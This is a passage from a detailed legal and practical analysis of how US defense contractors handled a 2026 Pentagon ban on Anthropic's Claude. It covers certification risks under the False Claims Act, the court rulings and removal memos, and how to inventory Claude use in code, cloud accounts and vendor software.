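The government may have a defense that McCarter & English did not discuss. Under the "sovereign acts" doctrine, it does not owe a contractor damages when a public and general measure, such as a new law, incidentally makes the contract harder to perform. A contractor could reply that the ban was neither public nor general, since Hegseth aimed it at one company and Davies carried it out through the Pentagon's own contracts. A written instruction naming the contract would also help the contractor here, because it would look much more like a customer's act than a legislature's.

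Refusing outright was still a poor option for most companies, because the government can generally end a contract for its own convenience and does not have to renew one. A company could avoid much of the risk by asking the contracting officer to confirm the scope and legal basis of the request before making any irreversible change, as Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) recommended in July.

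### What the certificates asked

According to Mayer Brown, the Pentagon's requests for certificates had different deadlines and wording depending on the agency, and even on the office within an agency. For some, a company only had to tick a box to show that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic products on a contract. Mayer Brown had seen one such sentence so badly drafted that a company could arguably have ticked either box.

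Prime contractors added their own forms, which often required more of subcontractors. Some sent long questionnaires about the subcontractor's use of Claude, its suppliers' use, any product "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic technology, and even its plans to adopt Claude. Others had the subcontractor either certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or admit to using them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Clause 52.204-30 requires only a reasonable inquiry, not an audit, so a small company could end up promising its prime more than the government required.

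Even a careful company might not know whether its answer was true. Franklin Turner, a lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that it was "really hard for most vendors to certify" that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. He gave the example of open-source code that came from Anthropic. One such case is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic created it and later gave it to a nonprofit foundation, so lawyers could argue over whether it is still an Anthropic product. TechNet and the other associations said contractors also often cannot identify code that Claude wrote for them before the ban. A contractor with such code in its product might truthfully say that it does not use Claude on the contract, but not that the product contains nothing made with Claude. In Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate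 the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026), technology contractors complained that the ambiguity left "traps" they could fall into without knowing it.

### What a company risks by signing

The greatest financial risk to contractors comes from the False Claims Act, which punishes companies for cheating the government. A company that breaks it can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. If a company certified that it had stopped using Claude and an engineer then kept using it on a manager's instructions, that engineer would have evidence for a suit and a financial reason to bring one.

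Lawyers had grounds to take the risk seriously in 2026. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) described the Act as the government's principal civil tool against fraud and said the administration was also using it to pursue policy goals. K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) said cases had historically concerned matters such as overbilling and false invoices, but the government and whistleblowers had tried broader theories over the past decade. Holland & Knight's *Anthropic, Supply Chain Risk and the Future of AI in Federal Contracting* (2026), the notice for an August webinar, warned that a wrong certificate could create liability even if it concerned a commercial AI tool. All three firms sell advice on such cases, but the Act has long covered this sort of signed statement to the government about a contract.

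A false certificate creates liability only if there is also a claim for payment, such as the company's next invoice. A subcontractor never bills the Pentagon, but it can still be liable if its false statement causes the prime to submit a false claim. The falsehood must also be "material," which roughly means capable of affecting the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement does not become material just because the government labels it a condition of payment, and that payment by the government despite knowing of the violation is strong evidence against materiality. A contractor could point out that the Pentagon itself kept using Claude for months after the designation. The government could reply with Davies's phrase, "an unacceptable supply chain risk."

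The company must also have acted "knowingly." Under the Act, this means that it actually knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The government does not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. Suppose a manager certifies that her company does not use Claude on a radar contract:

- She has seen the radar team's bills for Claude. That is actual knowledge.
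- She suspects that the team uses Claude and decides not to ask. That is deliberate ignorance.
- She also vouches for 40 subcontractors without contacting any of them. A court could well find this reckless.
- She asks the team, checks the accounts and writes to the software vendors, but one vendor wrongly tells her that its product does not contain Claude. Her certificate is false, but the company has probably not broken the Act, because an honest mistake does not count as knowing.

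A badly worded certificate makes this harder, since the company may honestly read it in a way that the government later rejects. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a company knowingly made a false claim depends on what it believed at the time, not on a reasonable interpretation its lawyers think of later. A company that signs an ambiguous certificate therefore has good reason to record how it understood the wording, and even better reason to tell the contracting officer.

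The person who signs may also face a criminal charge if the statement is false. Mayer Brown found that many of the primes' questionnaires ended by citing section 1001 of title 18, the federal law on false statements. A violation carries up to five years in prison in most cases, but prosecutors must show that the person acted "knowingly and willfully," which is harder to prove than recklessness. The law covers matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so it can apply to a form a subcontractor gives to a private company if the form concerns government work.

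### Narrower statements and the records behind them

The simplest way for a contractor to protect itself is to limit what it certifies. The hypothetical company with a Pentagon program and a chatbot for insurers cannot truthfully sign "we do not use Anthropic products" while the chatbot runs on Claude. Once the company has removed Claude from the Pentagon program and its engineers have stopped using it there, it can certify that, as of a given date and to the best of its knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, it does not use Anthropic products to perform that contract. Mayer Brown recommended this type of statement and also advised companies to name the relevant contract and clause, state any assumptions, and consider explaining any use of Claude that they meant to continue outside their Pentagon work.

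Davies demanded "full compliance," so a contracting officer may not accept a certificate full of reservations, and a prime contractor may prefer a competitor that signs without changes. Still, a company that cannot verify a broad statement gains little by signing it, because a dispute over wording in the summer would cost much less than a fraud case later. Small subcontractors are a greater concern because they may have neither the lawyers to draft a narrower statement nor the bargaining power to get one accepted.

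A company needs to be able to show how it reached the answer it signs. McCarter & English advised contractors to open a response file at once and to record each decision with a date and written approval. The same file could defend the company against a charge of recklessness and support a claim for its costs. The firm also recommended writing to the outside companies that run contractors' computer systems to ask whether they had built Claude into a shared service. It warned that removing Claude too hastily from systems that hold controlled unclassified information could weaken their security.

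Law firms disagreed about what contractors should do after finding Claude. Mayer Brown wanted them to make the three-day report. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* recommended starting the inquiry but holding off on immediate notice while the legal position was uncertain. Waiting works if the Section 4713 letter did not trigger clause 52.204-30. If a court ruled that it did, the company would have a dated file proving that it had found Claude and not reported it. For most companies, it would have been safer to tell the contracting officer while denying that the clause required it, although this could bring an order to remove Claude sooner.

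### Exemptions from the deadline

Davies allowed the use of Claude after day 180 only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances." A component had to request an exemption, and only she could grant it. The request had to concern critical work that directly supported national security operations and for which there was "no viable alternative." The component also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk during continued use. According to TechNet and the other associations, an exemption would be temporary, and the memo otherwise prohibited waivers.

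Under the memo, a contractor thus could not apply for itself, although clause 52.204-30 lets a company ask for a waiver on its own contract. It had to persuade its component to make the request. A contractor facing an expensive rebuild would want more time, but the component might not want to ask for it, because an official would have to tell the chief information officer in writing that the mission depended on a product the Secretary had declared a security risk. The contractor could supply evidence for the request, such as test results for the other models it had tried and an honest estimate of the replacement date.

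Much of what contractors did with Claude also fit the test poorly. A tool that sorts intelligence for a command during a war could qualify, but a coding assistant at a contractor's office almost certainly could not, even if losing it would delay the program, because it supports an operation only indirectly and competitors sell similar tools. Systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare had the best case, but Davies had told components to remove Anthropic's products from those systems first.

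"No viable alternative" is open to argument about timing. The trade associations told the court that some of their members would need at least six months to replace Claude and reach the same level of security. A company that started when it received notice on 5 April would finish in October at the earliest, after the original deadline of 2 September. Another model would exist on that date, but the system could not yet run on it safely. A component could reasonably say that it had no viable alternative that day, while Davies could answer that a late replacement is still an alternative.

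Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests" and saw the exemption as an admission that the ban would be hard to carry out. The trade associations called the exemption a "near-total prohibition on relief." The wording supports the associations, since every condition narrows the exemption and a single official applied all of them. Even if the contractor's component won an exemption, the company would still be using Claude on day 180, and a certificate of full compliance would be false unless it mentioned the exemption.

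## March and April 2026: first responses, an injunction and a reissued order

Some contractors began dropping Claude before any official had changed their contracts. According to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, Reuters reported on 3 March that Lockheed Martin and other contractors would probably remove Anthropic's technology from their supply chains. Hegseth's letters had not yet reached Anthropic, so the companies had only two social media posts to act on.

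Lockheed soon confirmed the report. It said it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look to other makers of language models, and it expected "minimal impacts," O'Brien and Toropin reported. Obeying at once did Lockheed little harm, and waiting could have annoyed its most important customer.

Smaller defense technology companies were cautious too. One investor told reporters that most of the companies in his portfolio had large defense contracts and were therefore "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements." A start-up that depends on one or two such contracts has good reason to be strict, because it could lose a contract long before a court ruled that it had been right to keep Claude.

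Microsoft, which also sells to the Pentagon, instead kept working with Anthropic outside defense. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft asked the California court for permission to file a brief in support of Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) lists no brief from a large weapons manufacturer by the court's 13 March deadline.

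It is unclear how many contractors dropped Claude in these weeks, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that contractors whose products used Claude began to reassess their reliance on it, "in many cases looking to terminate" it. The evidence came from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not contest.

### What the trade associations told the courts

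Four trade associations told the appeals court in Washington on 22 April that the effects had been swift: "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." The four were TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council.

The associations had a stake in the case because many of their members sell technology to the Pentagon on commercial terms. They feared that any company could be treated as Anthropic had been after a disagreement over those terms, and they asked the court to set the designation aside. Some of the lawyers on their brief had also appeared for Microsoft in California.

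The associations named no company, contract or sum of money, and did not say whether agencies had ended contracts with their members or members had ended contracts with Anthropic. They used the same sentence in a later brief in California, and the judge there quoted it in her August ruling as evidence that the ban could frighten other companies into silence. The vagueness does not make the account false, since contractors have an obvious reason not to complain about the Pentagon by name, but the account does not show how many contracts ended.

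The associations were more specific about re-engineering. Their members used Claude to write code at every level of their products and to test those products' security and performance, including against government-required security certifications. Some had recently begun using it to find and fix vulnerabilities. According to the brief, many had found no workable substitute for Claude in some of these tasks, and some might have to rebuild "mature and long-tested offerings." Members were already paying for new engineering, replacement products and legal advice.

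This is compatible with what Lockheed said. Lockheed mostly builds aircraft and missiles and was speaking only of its own work, while many of the associations' members sell software that contains Claude or that Claude helped write. Lockheed also had a motive to reassure its customers and shareholders, and the associations had a motive to show the court that the ban did harm.

The associations also complained that members were making irreversible decisions without answers to basic questions about Hegseth's ban on "commercial activity". They asked whether the ban was still coming and, if so, whether it covered code that Claude had written for a product already on sale to ordinary businesses. They also asked whether a cloud company that offered Claude beside dozens of other models would have to withdraw it from customers with no connection to the government. By 22 April these questions were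 less urgent than the associations implied in their brief, because the government had disowned the commercial ban in court and a judge had suspended it. But the suspension was temporary, and the government had appealed.

### Anthropic's forecast of its own losses

Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it about the ban, "expressing deep fear, confusion, and doubt." It forecast that if the ban stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars." In the Washington case, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

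Anthropic made these predictions when it had to prove serious harm to get an emergency order. Worried customers had not necessarily cancelled anything, and a forecast of losing between half and all of a revenue stream is very imprecise. The forecast also assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors, even on commercial work. The injunction invalidated that assumption within weeks, so later results cannot show whether the forecast was right. Anthropic's total revenue would be a poor test anyway, because growth among other customers could hide the loss of every defense contractor.

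Anthropic was meanwhile more optimistic in public. In its 5 March statement, Amodei wrote that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. Both accounts could be true if a few large customers provided much of the company's revenue. But the reassurance later weakened Anthropic's case in Washington.

### The injunction of 26 March

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in force until the court decides the case. She found that Anthropic would probably show that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and broken the rules for agency decisions. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quoted her remark that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude." She objected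 to the measures that went further.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the defendant agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or anything they had done in response to it. It also barred the Pentagon from enforcing two of its own measures:

- Hegseth's post of 27 February, including the ban on commercial activity with Anthropic
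- the Section 3252 letter and the formal decision behind it

Lin also barred the Pentagon from issuing or maintaining any instruction to a "contractor" that carried out either measure. This was probably the most useful part of the injunction for companies. If a contracting officer had sent a company a letter in March telling it to drop Claude, citing only Section 3252, the Pentagon could no longer rely on that letter once the injunction took effect.

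She delayed the injunction for seven days to give the government time to appeal, so it took effect on 2 April. The government appealed that day to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Later in April it asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled. The Ninth Circuit agreed, which left the injunction in force.

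Civilian work recovered quickly, at least formally. On 3 April, the General Services Administration announced that it was restoring Claude to its chat tool and purchasing catalog, and that it would again allow systems that integrate Anthropic's products, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The hypothetical company with an FDA contract could use Claude for that contract again, if the FDA still wanted it.

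Lin wrote that her order restored the status quo of 27 February and did not stop the Pentagon from moving to other AI providers, provided it followed the law. The Pentagon could still buy a competitor's model, let a contract expire, or use a contract's ordinary terms to have Claude replaced, but it could not invoke Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 letter to remove Claude.

If a program office wrote in April that it would like Claude out of a product by the summer, the contractor might have trouble telling whether the office was making a customer's lawful choice of software or carrying out a suspended order. The email might be identical in either case, so the contractor would have to ask which authority the official was using.

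### Did the injunction reach Section 4713?

Within hours of the ruling, Michael posted that the designation was "in full force and effect" under Section 4713, which he said was outside Lin's jurisdiction. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) found that lawyers disagreed about the injunction's scope. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that some "smart lawyers" he had talked to thought it did not affect the Section 4713 letter, but that one could also read the injunction as stopping the Pentagon from enforcing that letter.

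Lin's wording gives some support to the second reading. She barred the Pentagon from any other action to "further the purposes of" Hegseth's post, in which he had ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Section 4713 letter made that designation.

The first reading still seems stronger. Lin named only the Section 3252 letter, though Anthropic had received both letters on the same day. Congress had also given the appeals court in Washington exclusive jurisdiction over claims under Section 4713, so it would be odd for a trial judge in San Francisco to block a decision under that law by implication. A&O Shearman told contractors that some of their obligations under Section 4713 continued despite the injunction. That was the safer assumption for a company with Claude in a Pentagon product, especially after 8 April.

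### The refusal of 8 April

On 11 March, Anthropic had asked the Washington court, known as the D.C. Circuit, to stay the Section 4713 designation, or suspend it during the case. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused on 8 April without deciding whether the designation was lawful. They wrote in their *Order* (2026) that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found no precedent that shed much light on them.

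A court deciding on a stay considers how likely the applicant is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. The judges skipped the first question and weighed the harms. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but considered the amount unclear, and cited Amodei's statement about the "vast majority" of customers. They also found no sign that the company had stopped expressing its views during the lawsuit.

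They weighed this against the needs of a military at war. They wrote that a stay would force the military to "prolong" dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services." They thought that making the Pentagon keep using Anthropic's technology, "whether directly or through contractors," would be a substantial imposition.

Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) pointed out that this differed sharply from Lin's view that an injunction would not force the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin's argument was stronger for the Pentagon's own purchases, because a customer can stop using a product without declaring its maker a security risk. The D.C. Circuit's point is stronger for contractors, because without Section 4713 the Pentagon would have had to remove Claude from their products contract by contract, and some products would have kept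 it for longer.

The judges also wrote that the Pentagon had prohibited contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, but not from using Claude on work for other customers. This left unclear whether the ban covered a company that bought Claude through Amazon. The judges told both sides to address whether the Pentagon had yet taken any specific procurement action under Section 4713, and set the argument for 19 May.

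| Measure | Position on 26 March | Position after 8 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's directive to agencies | In force | Suspended |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Never withdrawn, though disowned in court | Suspended |
| Section 3252 letter | In force | Suspended |
| Section 4713 letter | In force | In force |
| Davies's removal order | 6 March memo, deadline 2 September | 2 April memo, deadline 29 September |

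Kilpatrick concluded that companies could do business with both Anthropic and the military, but could not use Claude on the affected Pentagon contracts. It described the surviving ban as covering work on "covered systems." That term comes from Section 3252, the suspended law. Section 4713 reaches much further, so a contractor with an ordinary office program for the Pentagon had little reason to be reassured by the phrase.

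The firm advised clients to keep auditing their use of Claude and to make no permanent decisions yet. Companies had reasons to wait. According to news reports the trade associations cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's new model Mythos in April, and Trump said on 21 April that a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon was possible. But waiting made sense only for companies that could replace Claude quickly, because the D.C. Circuit did not rule until 25 September, four days before the later of Davies's two deadlines.

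### The memo of 2 April

Davies issued her second removal memo on 2 April, the day the injunction took effect. Breaking Defense, which obtained the memo, found it almost identical to the first, "word by word." The key difference was that Davies had left out the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk," which CBS News had quoted from the March memo. The 180 days restarted from the new date, making the deadline 29 September, 27 days later than before. An official website for reporting compliance gave the same date.

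Breaking Defense did not report whether Davies kept the 30-day period for notifying contractors. She probably did, since it found only one key difference, and that would have given contracting officers until Saturday 2 May. They may not have treated the date as firm. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, and an officer who had written to contractors in March might have seen no need to write again.

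Many contractors probably did not know about the new deadline. The trade associations were still citing the March memo on 22 April, and the 29 September deadline did not become public until Breaking Defense reported it in July. General Atomics' April notice to its suppliers gave neither the memo's date nor a final deadline, but it contained the phrase that Davies had dropped, so the company had evidently worked from the March version. Mistakenly planning for 2 September was harmless for a prime contractor, but a small subcontractor could lose 27 days because a company above it was using an old memo.

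#### Which law supported it?

Breaking Defense did not report the legal basis for the new memo. Section 3252 is the least likely basis, because from that day Lin's order barred the Pentagon from issuing instructions to carry out the Section 3252 designation.

Section 4713 was still available, and Michael had said publicly that the Pentagon was relying on it. That would explain why Davies thought she could keep applying the ban to contractors, but not why she dropped the reference to supply chain risk, since Hegseth had made that same finding under Section 4713 and no court had suspended the finding. Like the March memo, the new one ordered the removal of installed software, an action that Section 4713 does not list.

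The Pentagon could also have relied on its ordinary power to decide what runs on its networks, which requires no finding about Anthropic and which Lin had expressly left intact. This power best explains the words missing from the memo, and it is enough to support ordering components to remove Claude from their own systems. It is much weaker support for telling a company what its engineers may use in its own offices, which depends on the contract. The most plausible reading, inferred from the wording and the dates, is that the memo rested on ordinary authority for the Pentagon's systems and on Section 4713, where it applied, for contractors.

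#### Was it a response to the injunction?

The timing suggests that Davies rewrote the memo because of the injunction, and the government's compliance report provides some further evidence. Lin had ordered the government to report by 6 April on how it was complying. According to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), the report listed a memorandum that the Pentagon had issued to senior leadership on 2 April. The government also said that the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers."

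The government was probably referring to Davies's new memo, since the date matches and she had also addressed her March memo to senior Pentagon leadership. But MLex did not describe the April memorandum's contents or say who signed it. The Pentagon could have sent its leaders a separate notice about the injunction on the same day, as other agencies did when they distributed copies of Lin's order to their staff.

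If it was, the government told the court that it was complying through an order that still removed Claude from every Pentagon system and still applied to contractors. In its defense, the government could cite Lin's statement that the Pentagon was free to change providers. Anthropic could answer that leaving out a few words did not change the memo's purpose, and that Lin had also prohibited actions that furthered the purposes of Hegseth's post. Contractors could not safely ignore the memo while that argument was unresolved, because the Section 4713 letter gave the Pentagon a separate ground for the same demand.

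The omission of Davies's warning from the April memo could still help a contractor accused of signing a false certificate under that memo. The government would have to use Hegseth's Section 4713 letter instead of the warning to show that the use of Claude was material, and the contractor could ask why Davies had removed it.

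## May to August 2026: finding and reporting every use of Claude

Davies gave orders to officials in the April memo, and they took weeks to write their own. The Air Force issued its order on 21 May. Breaking Defense, which obtained a copy, reported that the order was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO." The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, telling them to find every use of Anthropic's products, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September.

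| Period | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davies's memo to the Air Force order | 2 April to 21 May | 49 |
| Air Force order to the laboratory's notice | 21 May to 9 July | 49 |
| Notice to the contractors' reports | 9 July to 1 August | 23 |
| Reports to removal | 1 August to 1 September | 31 |
| Removal to the Pentagon's deadline | 1 September to 29 September | 28 |

Officials had therefore used 98 of the 180 days before the laboratory sent this notice. The laboratory kept the last 28 for its own paperwork, including contract changes, which left contractors 54 days to find and remove Claude. The first of the laboratory's two deadlines, 1 August, was a Saturday.

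Some companies had more warning. The laboratory told contractors that had already answered "a prior notification" to disregard the new one, and General Atomics had alerted its suppliers in April. But a company that waited for its customer to notify it had about three weeks to search everything it used.

The laboratory asked about Anthropic products anywhere in a contractor's systems, according to Breaking Defense. That went beyond Davies's order, which covered only Pentagon contracts. A company that took the notice literally would have reported its marketing staff's use of Claude and ended it a month later, though no law required that. It could instead report only the uses connected with its laboratory contracts and say that it had limited its answer to them.

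### Other components and the reporting form

No Army or Navy notice to contractors seems to have become public. Components other than the Air Force probably sent notices too, because in July Mayer Brown described varied requests from several agencies, though it didn't name them. The Air Force is therefore the only service whose instructions outsiders can trace from Davies's memo to the companies, and its dates may not be typical.

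A company could not safely reuse an answer either. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) warned in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, a September analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, that a contractor's answer on one contract might not be what another customer was asking for. A contractor working for several prime contractors could receive several different certificates in the same week, according to Mayer Brown.

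Contractors reported their use of Anthropic's products through an online form that Microsoft hosted and anyone could open. Breaking Defense did not publish the questions. Mayer Brown recommended that each response identify the contract, the clause, the product, where the company uses it and whether that use is part of performing the contract. The company should also explain whether removal would affect the cost, the schedule or the mission. If an online form has no room for all this, the company can put it in a letter to the contracting officer and keep dated copies of the form and the letter. It should probably leave details of how a sensitive system works out of a form that is open to the public.

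### How to build an inventory

A company can sensibly start with its contracts, because the same Claude subscription may be forbidden on one and allowed on another. It lists every Pentagon contract and subcontract, who has asked about Anthropic on each, and which supply chain clauses each contains. It can then sort its uses of Claude into Mayer Brown's categories: performing a contract, running business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial activities. Business systems cause most of the difficulty, because a firm's document storage or help desk may serve both the radar team and the sales team.

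The next job is to map the software and cloud services, which McCarter & English advised contractors to do before removing anything. The firm said to include development environments, security platforms, compliance tools and custom applications. Anthropic's own tools include Claude.ai, the coding assistant Claude Code, and Cowork, according to PromptArmor's *Anthropic Alternatives for Government Contractors*. Purchasing records should show the company's subscriptions, but an employee may have paid for one with a personal card and expensed it. National Law Review noted in August that business units had often adopted AI tools independently, so the head of IT may not know about all of them.

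Engineers can then search the company's code and network logs. A program that calls Claude directly usually contains Anthropic's client library, an access key, or the address of Anthropic's API. A program that calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock contacts Amazon's address instead, so a search for Anthropic's address would miss it. Engineers therefore also have to search for the model's identifier, which on Bedrock includes the word "anthropic" and may be in a settings file or a database rather than in the code. The company's Amazon account logs can show which models it has called, for as far back as it has kept the logs.

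None of these searches will find Claude inside a service that another company runs. When an employee types a question into a vendor's website and the vendor's servers pass it to Claude, the contractor's logs show only a visit to the vendor. The contractor has to ask its vendors, including the outside firms that manage its computers and security. Useful questions for any vendor include:

- Does any feature send data to an Anthropic model, either directly or through a cloud provider?
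- Can the customer turn that feature off or choose another model?
- Do the vendor's own suppliers use Anthropic models to provide the service?
- Will the vendor give notice before it adds one?

For each use, the company should record who looked, when, what they searched for and what they found. It should also keep the vendors' replies and note which vendors did not reply. Before the search, it should decide who will report any use it finds, since clause 52.204-30, where it applies, allows only three business days to report.

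An inventory goes out of date quickly. A vendor may add Claude to a product in an ordinary update, or buy a company whose product already contains it. In a personal blog post, *"We Don't Use Anthropic." Think Carefully Before You Put That In Writing*, Meyer described a customer ordering his friend's company to stop using all Anthropic tools immediately. He advised against a quick promise to comply, which he called "functionally unverifiable," because the company would have to keep monitoring every tool it used, several layers deep.

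He is right about a promise that covers a whole company indefinitely. A statement about one contract on one date is much easier to check, though the company has to repeat the search before it signs again. A contractor that reported to the laboratory on 1 August would have needed a second search before confirming removal on 1 September.

### Claude inside a vendor's software

The laboratory's notice covered "products or services provided by Anthropic, PBC" and its subsidiaries or "affiliated offices or entities." If a contractor's project management tool has an assistant that runs on Claude, the contractor could argue that it uses nothing "provided by Anthropic," because Anthropic provides the model to the vendor and the vendor provides the tool to the contractor.

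That argument is weak because the Pentagon got Claude mainly through Palantir and the cloud providers, so a ban that ignored indirect supply would have missed most of the Claude it was supposed to remove. Breaking Defense also read the wording as covering applications that rely on Anthropic without the user's knowledge. Some prime contractors removed the doubt by asking about such products explicitly in their questionnaires.

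Whether the contractor uses the tool to perform the contract matters more. If the radar team plans its work in the project management tool, that probably counts. If the company's payroll software has a help chatbot that runs on Claude, the link to the radar contract is very weak, even though the company uses the software to pay the radar team. Mayer Brown's category of business systems that "support federal work" could include both. A contractor that is unsure could turn off the feature, which often costs less than a legal opinion.

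Lawyers disagreed about how soon contractors had to act. The National Law Review article of 3 August advised them to find out whether they could disable Claude in their vendors' products, to prepare in case the restrictions took effect. It focused on the California injunction and did not mention the Section 4713 letter. Mayer Brown had written 19 days earlier that the Section 4713 designation was in effect and that agencies were telling contractors to comply with it. A laboratory contractor with a removal date of 1 September had much better reason to follow Mayer Brown.

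The laboratory almost certainly did not mean "affiliated entities" to include Google. As Meyer pointed out, Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic and offers Claude to its cloud customers, while also selling its own model, Gemini. If a large shareholder counted as an affiliate, contractors would have had to remove Google's products as well. But federal procurement rules treat companies as affiliates only if one controls the other or a third controls both, and a 14 percent stake does not normally give control.

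### A cloud service that offers many models

A company with an Amazon Bedrock account can call Claude, but it may have used only other makers' models. The laboratory asked about use, so access to Claude should not count by itself, though the company still has to check that nobody has selected it. In an ordinary development account, an engineer may be able to switch models by changing one setting, so a written policy against Claude is poor protection compared with a technical block on Anthropic's models.

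Automatic selection is harder to control. Meyer cited LangChain and CrewAI, frameworks for building AI agents, which can send individual tasks within a larger job to Anthropic models. A program might use Gemini for most requests and switch to Claude only when Gemini is slow or unavailable. Engineers could test it for a week without seeing a call to Claude, so they would have to read the list of permitted models, including the backups, and remove Claude from it.

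A subcontractor with an Amazon Bedrock account might hesitate to certify that an audit had found no Anthropic products, since Claude is still one of the models Amazon offers there. It could more safely state that it had blocked access to Anthropic's models in the account it used for the contract, and that its logs showed no calls to them since a given date.

### Code and documents that Claude wrote earlier

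The laboratory ordered the removal of "products and services," which on an ordinary reading does not include a function that Claude wrote for a contractor in 2025. Anthropic's commercial terms give the customer ownership of what Claude produces, and the function runs without any connection to Anthropic. Michael's fear that Anthropic might alter its model during a war does not apply, because altering the model would not change code it had already written. Davies's March warning about vulnerabilities is a little more relevant, since a model can write insecure code. But so can a person, and the remedy in both cases is to review and test the code.

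The contrary argument is that the restriction covers how a company performs a contract as well as what it delivers. If an engineer wrote part of a radar program with Claude, she used Claude to perform the contract, even if she has since cancelled her subscription. But removing Claude now would not undo that use. A contracting officer who wanted the code rewritten would be asking for something Davies had not clearly ordered, and the contractor would have a fair claim for the cost.

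It may also be impossible to find all of this code. ACT | The App Association's *Brief of Amicus Curiae of the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT)* (2026) describes situations based on talks with the trade group's members, mostly small software developers. In one, a two-person start-up that sells logistics software to a Pentagon prime wrote all its testing software with Claude Code, and nothing in the product it ships identifies the tool. In another, a defense contractor's developer relies on more than 800 open-source packages and cannot know which of their volunteer maintainers used Claude. In a third, a supplier's project management vendor had recently rebuilt its interface with Claude Code, and the supplier has no contractual right to learn how the vendor writes software.

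ACT | The App Association told the court that no tool exists to find code written with Claude's help once software has shipped. That is fair for another company's finished product, but a contractor can search the change records for its own code. Claude Code by default adds a line crediting Claude when it records a change, though developers can switch this off, and code copied from a chat window carries no such line. A search can therefore prove that Claude helped with some of the code, but can't rule out that it helped with the rest.

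Continuing to use Claude on new work is riskier than keeping old code. Washington Technology reported in the spring that Labrynth, which makes AI software for permits and compliance, had moved its customers' products from Claude to Gemini, but its engineers kept using Claude for coding, design and prototypes. Labrynth was responding to Trump's government-wide order, not to the Air Force, and it was reasonable at the time to distinguish between the product and the engineers' tools. That distinction would be hard to defend under the laboratory's notice if the engineers were working on a laboratory contract.

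An industry representative told the same publication that some companies used Claude only to test a product's security or review its code. These companies also delivered nothing containing Claude. Under Section 4713, the government would probably count testing for a Pentagon contract as part of performing that contract.

### Open-source code from Anthropic: the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the easiest case for testing Franklin Turner's example of open-source code that originated at Anthropic. A company that wants an AI model to use its parts database can write a small program, called an MCP server, that offers functions such as looking up a part number. Any AI application that follows the standard can call those functions. If the application uses Gemini or an OpenAI model, no data has to go to Anthropic.

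Anthropic published MCP as open source in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. Contractors that downloaded MCP's code in 2026 got it from a project Anthropic no longer owned, but a copy downloaded from Anthropic in early 2025 probably contains a copyright notice with Anthropic's name. An engineer searching for "anthropic" would find that notice even if the contractor had never used Claude.

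Under the laboratory's wording, the later download is probably outside the order. Anthropic helped found the foundation but does not control it alone, so the foundation is hard to call an "affiliated entity". The earlier download is less certain, since software that a company gives away can still be its product. But removing it would do little for security, because the code runs on the contractor's own machines, where its engineers can read it, and Anthropic cannot change a copy the contractor already has.

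Removing MCP could make it harder to replace Claude, because the contractor may need the protocol to connect the new model to the same database. A certificate that asks about anything "integrated with Anthropic technology" might cover MCP, so a subcontractor could keep the code and add a sentence saying where it came from and that it makes no calls to Anthropic.

Anthropic's client library for programmers is also open source, but its main purpose is to send requests to Claude. If a Pentagon product still contains the library, engineers should check whether any part of the program uses it, and then delete the library.

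### A subcontractor two tiers below the prime

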